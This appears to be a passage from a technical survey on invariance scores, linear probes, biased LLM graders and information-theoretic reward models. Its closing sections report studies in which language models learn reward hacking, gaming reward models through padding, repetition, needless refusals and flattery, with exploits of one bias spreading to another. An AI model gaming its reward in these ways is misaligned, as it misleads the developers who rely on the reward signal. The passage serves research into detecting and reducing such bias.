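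A wider comparison of training methods also found no link between invariance and accuracy. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) fitted linear probes to predict the environment from every layer of networks trained with 22 methods from the DomainBed collection. The methods rarely removed information about the environment from the representation. On rotated digits, CDANN, which trains its encoder to hide the environment, was 97% accurate in new environments, and CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of representations, was 98% accurate. The probe on the last hidden layer identified the rotation 55% of the time for CDANN and 26% for CORAL.

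Methods often had higher accuracy in new environments when more information about the domain could be read from their models' layers, the opposite of what one would expect from the case for invariance. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlations were between 0.62 and 0.97 in every layer except the first, where the correlation was −0.59. On rotated digits, they were between 0.75 and 0.90 in the first three layers and 0.03 in the last.

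A simple explanation is that some methods damaged the whole representation, since a network that has lost most of its information about the image will do badly at both tasks. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz excluded four methods from the PACS analysis because their accuracy was far below previously published results. They excluded none from the analysis of VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, although four methods had accuracies of 44% to 53% while the others reached 65% to 76%. The correlations in the last three layers were 0.84 to 0.87. When they instead compared held-out environments within a single method, most correlations on VLCS became negative, though each was computed from very few points. Domain information measured by a probe therefore needs to be interpreted together with label information, as when Achille and Soatto tracked both I(Z;Y) and I(Z;N).

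### How invariance scores rank against other predictors

Researchers who introduce a score usually test it on a few datasets they chose themselves. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting performance from unlabelled test data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It ranked models of different architectures together, which is harder than ranking variants of one network. One of the ten methods was neighbourhood invariance, which was not tested on the two text datasets.

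The table covers the other 27 datasets and the four predictors that Yu and colleagues judged best overall. Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the predicted labels with the label frequencies in familiar data and applies a threshold to the mismatch between them. All values except the counts are Spearman correlations between predicted and actual performance.

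| Predictor | Mean | Median | Datasets above 0.7 | Tumour benchmark | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.65 | 0.81 | 18 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.67 | −0.88 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.51 | 0.79 | 15 | −0.51 | −0.79 |

On a typical dataset, neighbourhood invariance is as good as the other predictors. It had the highest correlation of all ten on two shifted versions of CIFAR-10 (0.87 and 0.83) and on the photographs chosen to fool ImageNet networks (0.82). Its mean is low because it ranked models in roughly the wrong order on a few datasets, including the tumour benchmark, cell images from new experimental batches (−0.54) and CheXpert chest X-rays (−0.79). Two predictors not shown in the table, both based on how widely a model spreads its predictions or features over the classes, had slightly higher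 means but much lower medians.

Shortcuts explain some of these failures. The test data for Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert consist only of a group that breaks the usual association, such as water birds photographed on land. A model that relies on the background will classify such a bird as a land bird even when the image is slightly altered, so its predictions are stable but wrong, like those of the colour predictor. The correlations for neighbourhood invariance on these three datasets were −0.19, 0.03 and −0.79. Yu and colleagues checked whether these results arose only because each test group belongs to one class. On PACS, which has no such association, the correlations for neighbourhood invariance within each class were 0.76 to 0.85.

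This weakness matters because shortcuts are the main reason to want a safeguard such as an invariance score. Confidence and agreement measures don't generally solve the problem, because models that rely on shortcuts are also confident and tend to agree with each other. ATC's correlation was never strongly negative, but it was only 0.05 on CheXpert. A measure of how well a model's features separate into clusters had the highest correlation on CheXpert, 0.78, but was unreliable on many other datasets.

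ODP-Bench does not include in-distribution accuracy among the predictors it compares. Accuracy on ImageNet has an almost perfect linear relation to accuracy on ImageNet-V2, where neighbourhood invariance had a correlation of 0.85. A user with labelled ImageNet images would have made better predictions from accuracy on those images. High correlations on such datasets are therefore weaker evidence for a predictor than high correlations on datasets where that linear relation fails.

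Recent work on performance estimation has focused on confidence and on outside models. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct a model's confidence separately for each class before using it to estimate accuracy and other metrics. A single correction for all classes can be badly wrong for rare ones.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP, a second model trained on much broader data, to estimate the accuracy of the model under test. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's predictions to match the tested model's confidence, then averages the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It estimates accuracy from how well the tested model agrees with this average. Over 18 test settings, the estimated error rates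 were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for COTT and 8.45 for ATC. The comparison did not include an invariance score, so it does not show whether one would have done better or worse.

The outside model, CLIP, explains only part of FRAP's performance. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still below that of ATC. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.32 points. An outside model can in principle reveal a stable, confident mistake that any score based on the tested model alone would miss, but only if it does not rely on the same shortcut as the tested model.

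## Tests on language models

Language models often grade other models' answers, and these graders also rely on shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several of these shortcuts and measures them by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type.

Nuisances like these are easy to count but hard to separate from the label. The experimenters could remove the colour from a digit without changing its shape, but a longer answer may be more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that some of the correlation between length and score reflects genuine content. Deleting the word "not" from a review can change the opinion it expresses as well as its style.

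The information measures are also harder to compute for language models. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, represents each token with 3,584 numbers at every layer, which is too many for most estimators of I(X;Z). Developers seldom disclose the full training text, so researchers usually have no record of environments and no clear way to separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. They therefore tend to start from an existing language model and control only the smaller dataset on which they train a probe, a grader or a reward model. In the experiments below, "training distribution" means that smaller dataset.

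### Equally accurate probes

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied probes that turn a model's hidden state into a score for some concept, such as whether a review praises the service. The usual evidence for such a score is that it predicts the concept on new texts. If the target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, the scores T and T + ½N both rank every text with T = 1 above every text with T = 0. Both therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though only the second score changes when N changes.

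Klein compared many probes in four settings. The last two columns of the table concern edits that are meant to change only the nuisance.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits | Edits that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Product reviews | Negative or positive | Contains a negation | 1,427 | 58% |
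| Product reviews | Negative or positive | Written in the first person | 1,083 | 68% |

Klein took hidden states at seven layers of two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and averaged them over the tokens of each text. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes. These used the direction between the two class averages, logistic regression, or partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. Another 35 linear probes used logistic regression after Klein had removed the directions along which the nuisance differed within each class.

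In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50% it carries no information about the target, and at 90% it carries 0.531 bits, the same as colour in the shape-and-colour example.

Klein measured dependence on the nuisance in two ways. *Leakage at fixed target* uses only labelled texts:

leakage = ½ Σ_t |AUROC(score → N | T = t) − ½|

The measure is zero if, within each target class, the score ranks texts by the nuisance no better than chance, and ½ if the score separates them perfectly. This is a ranking version of conditional invariance, applied to a single score instead of a whole representation.

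*Edit-based sensitivity* uses pairs of texts that differ in the nuisance:

CF_N = (average change in the score when an edit flips only N) / (average gap in score between the two target classes)

The change is positive if the score moves in the direction implied by the training correlation. The gap is measured on test data in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated. A value of 0 means no net shift, and a value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class.

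### Checking the edits

The sensitivity score is reliable only if the edits are good. Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, Klein used a language model, gpt-oss-120b. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, and replaced short phrases in the product reviews, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails".

Two language models then judged each pair, without knowing which text had been edited or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found no change in the target, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Both also had to agree that the nuisance had changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this instead. For those reviews, the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong in both versions. As a baseline, *placebo* edits replaced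 neutral words with synonyms, to show how much a score changes when neither the target nor the nuisance has changed.

According to human labels, which were available for the restaurant reviews, 94% of the pairs that passed the filter were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs judged, but the filter also rejected half of the correct pairs. The negation edits are the least trustworthy. Two other language models each read 100 of the accepted product-review edits and judged 12% to 22% of those involving negation to be wrong.

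### What the probes responded to

The next table gives results for training data in which nuisance and target matched 90% of the time. The sensitivity ranges cover standard probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01. The last two columns show how standard probes within 0.01 of the best performed on only those texts where nuisance and target disagreed, as after the colour flip.

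| Setting | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma | AUROC after reversal, Qwen | AUROC after reversal, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 | 0.44–0.69 | 0.57–0.82 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.87–0.96 |
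| Sentiment / first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.84–0.96 |

Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score of one of the best Qwen probes 83% of the way to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The same group of probes did little better than guessing on reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse.

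AUROC did not reliably predict sensitivity. Among standard probes with AUROC within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. Ordinary AUROC predicted performance after the reversal more reliably, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.87 across the four settings.

That relation did not hold in a fifth setting, which Klein reports only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. The target was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. The correlation between ordinary AUROC and AUROC after the reversal was −0.47 for Qwen and −0.25 for Gemma. The most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The edits do not affect this finding, which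 is based only on labelled comments.

The training data explain most of the systematic sensitivity. In the original product reviews, the first person is almost equally common in negative and positive texts (66% and 68%), whereas negation is much more common in negative texts (64%, against 30% of positive ones). Yet when both nuisances matched the target in 90% of training examples, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. With decorrelated training data, the best probes' sensitivity was within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of product reviews.

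Restaurant reviews were a partial exception. The best Qwen probes still had a sensitivity of 0.02 to 0.28 after decorrelated training, and larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled in this average. The median absolute change was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, though the placebo edits were also smaller rewrites. Part of the reason is that the model represents the two opinions in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 between them, so a probe for one picks up some of the other even when the two are uncorrelated in the training data.

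Someone with nuisance labels but no edited texts can still choose a better probe. Klein selected the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where target and nuisance disagreed. For Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies. When the candidates also included probes with nuisance directions removed, the sensitivity fell to 0.34 and 0.03. The average loss in ordinary AUROC was at most 0.012. Selecting for low leakage was less reliable, since it lowered the sensitivity on restaurant reviews and biographies but raised the sensitivity to negation, from 0.04 to 0.07 for Qwen.

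These results come from linear probes on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each test covers one named nuisance. Klein also created the correlations by resampling. A 90% match is close to the natural rate for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, but it is artificial for the first person. The scores measure how a probe responds to text, so they do not show whether the language model uses the same information when it writes an answer.

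### Association and response

Mutual information shows whether a score and a nuisance are associated, while an edit tests whether the score responds to the nuisance. In the shape-and-colour example, the representation Z = S carries 0.119 bits about colour, but repainting an image would not change Z. Conditioning on the label removes the association in that example, but not in every case. Suppose a score tracks how good the service was, and restaurants with excellent service also tend to have excellent food. Among reviews that praise the service, the score will still be associated with the opinion of the food, so the leakage is above zero even though rewriting the food sentence would not change the score.

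Edits can also be used to measure the size of a response, which mutual information can miss because it does not depend on scale. CF_N divides the change in the score by the gap between the classes, so a change much smaller than the gap gives a value near zero.

A drawback of testing with edits is that each edit must change the nuisance and nothing else. After decorrelated training, removing a negation moved the sentiment score slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected under the shortcut. Klein suggests that replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion stronger. If so, the probe was responding correctly to an imperfect edit. An information measure needs no edits, but a probe's failure to find the nuisance is only weak evidence that it is absent.

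### A grader that favoured translated text

In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained a grader with an information penalty, whereas Klein chose among probes on a fixed representation. They tested whether language models that compare two answers favour machine-translated text over text by human authors. They made the machine version by translating the human one into another language and back. They kept the lengths within 5% of each other and showed each pair in both orders. Their bias score is the share of consistent verdicts that chose the machine version. For GPT-4o, this score was higher in languages with less available text.

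Two properties of a text predicted which version a grader would choose: how closely its hidden states resembled those of English text, and how predictable it was given its English translation. The researchers treated both as nuisances, N. Their method, DIBJudge, has one encoder for the representation Z that the grader uses and another for a representation Z_b that is meant to absorb the nuisances. It minimises

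−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) − γ I(Z_b;N) + λ I(Z;Z_b)

The first two terms form an ordinary bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues added the others because compression alone may drop useful features and keep a simpler shortcut, as it does with shape and colour. In practice, they replaced I(X;Z) with the usual variational upper bound and I(Z;Z_b) with the squared covariances between the two representations. Small covariances imply little mutual information if the variables are jointly normal, but not in general, as shown by the earlier example of two units that encode a colour only jointly.

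DIBJudge and an existing grader, mR3, were both built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same data. On a benchmark covering 23 languages, DIBJudge was right in 91.4% of comparisons and mR3 in 88.6%. On another covering 18 languages, the figures were 87.5% and 85.3%. The next table gives the bias scores on news summaries.

| Languages | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary bottleneck | DIBJudge |
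|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much available text | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| Moderate amount | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| Little available text | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.069 |

Compression alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning in the second and third rows, but for less than a quarter in the first. The scores are hard to interpret as absolute measures of bias. Even the base model chose the human text in more than 80% of its consistent verdicts. In some test pairs the machine version has an error, so the right score is zero. In others both versions are correct, and a grader with no preference would score about 0.5, so a score near zero would indicate a preference for human text.

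Two biases that the training did not target provide more direct evidence on shift. On held-out preference data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its rating was 0.55 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.48 with an ordinary bottleneck and 0.31 with DIBJudge. The model's tendency to prefer its own answers was 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues also probed the representations, which few studies of graders with a penalty could do without knowing each text's origin. After ordinary fine-tuning, a linear probe told human from machine text 82.4% of the time. By Fano's inequality, if the two kinds are equally common, that representation carries at least 0.33 of the possible 1 bit about a text's origin. The probe was right 96.1% of the time on Z_b and 50.3% of the time on Z, which is chance. A nonlinear probe might still succeed on Z, because the training penalised only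 covariances.

It is less clear which part of the objective lowered the bias score. The score was 0.053 with only the covariance penalty, 0.124 with only compression, and 0.031 with all the terms. But without the term that trains Z_b to capture the nuisances, it is not obvious why making Z uncorrelated with Z_b should remove them from Z. The full method's score also ranges from 0.031 to 0.147 across the paper's comparisons, so scores from different comparisons cannot be judged against each other. In a test on Llama-3-8B, replacing the covariances with MINE, one of the critics described earlier, gave almost the same bias score (0.145 against 0.142) and roughly doubled the training time.

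### Reward models and the shift that training creates

Developers use a reward model to grade the answers of another language model during training. They first fit the reward model to pairs of answers that people have ranked, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The second step causes a distribution shift, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any that people ranked. If the reward model has learned that longer answers usually win, the language model can raise its reward by padding its answers, which is called reward hacking.

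Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

where Y records which answer people preferred. This has the form of Fischer's conditional bottleneck, but in practice they penalised the distance of each encoding from a single standard normal distribution, as in the ordinary variational method. The penalty has no term for length or any other named nuisance. It therefore offers no guarantee against a shortcut that predicts people's choices. Their best setting was β = 0.1, and at that weight the exact bottleneck would keep only the colour in the shape-and-colour example.

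The researchers used a larger reward model in place of a human to rank the training answers, so that they could observe reward hacking directly. When they trained a language model against a standard reward model, the reward from that model kept rising while the larger model's score eventually fell. With InfoRM both kept rising, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the rankings. They also trained the reward models on one collection of instructions, AlpacaFarm, and the language model on another, Flan. The larger model's score dropped considerably with the standard reward model but stayed fairly stable with InfoRM.

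In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with four language models. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy over two familiar test sets and four unfamiliar ones.

| Built on | Familiar data, standard | Familiar data, InfoRM | Unfamiliar data, standard | Unfamiliar data, InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
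| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 73.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

InfoRM was more accurate than the standard model in all 16 comparisons on unfamiliar data, by 2.0 points on average, and about equally accurate on familiar data. The gain on unfamiliar data therefore does not come from a general improvement in accuracy, except perhaps with Llama3-8B. The gain shrank as the standard model got better, from 3.5 points with Llama2-7B to 1.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, and it is unclear how much would remain with much larger models.

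Language models trained against InfoRM also wrote shorter answers. This suggests that the reward model relied less on length, but the evidence is indirect, because it comes from the language model's behaviour and not from a measurement of how many bits about length the reward model's representation contains. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answers. If GPT-4 favours long answers, as many graders do, this bias would have counted against InfoRM.

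InfoRM's advantage was smaller when the standard model had a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their values before this training. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM model built on Qwen2.5-7B in 69.7% of cases and the standard model in 5.9%. With the safeguard added to the standard model, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM in 29.7% of cases and the standard model in 37.8%. Some reward hacking, such as excessive caution, remained on these prompts.

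The researchers therefore also used the compressed representation to measure how far each new answer lay from the answers the language model gave before reward training, scaled by how much those answers varied in each direction. Answers that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking, because they were repetitive, off-topic or too cautious, lay much further away. In a standard reward model's representation, distant answers were often normal. Penalising this distance during training changed the result on the harmlessness prompts to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, training colon-tissue and other image classifiers for their task had made unrelated images harder to detect. The two findings are compatible if repetition and needless refusals affect features that a reward model has to keep anyway.

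All these studies compare models trained with a penalty to models trained without one. The grader study and the two reward-model studies don't test whether an estimate of mutual information correlates with accuracy under shift across many language models. Researchers have done this kind of test with invariance scores for image classifiers. Ng and colleagues came closest for text, but their score measures how stable a classifier's predictions are rather than information in bits.

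Flattery is a harder nuisance to handle than length because no simple count measures it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests reward models on answers that flatter the user but are wrong, and reports that explicitly removing the bias leaves a reward model less susceptible to them than standard training does. Removing one named bias may not be enough, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploit a preference for length and answers that exploit a preference for flattery occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's representation. A language model they trained to exploit only one of these preferences also exploited the other more.
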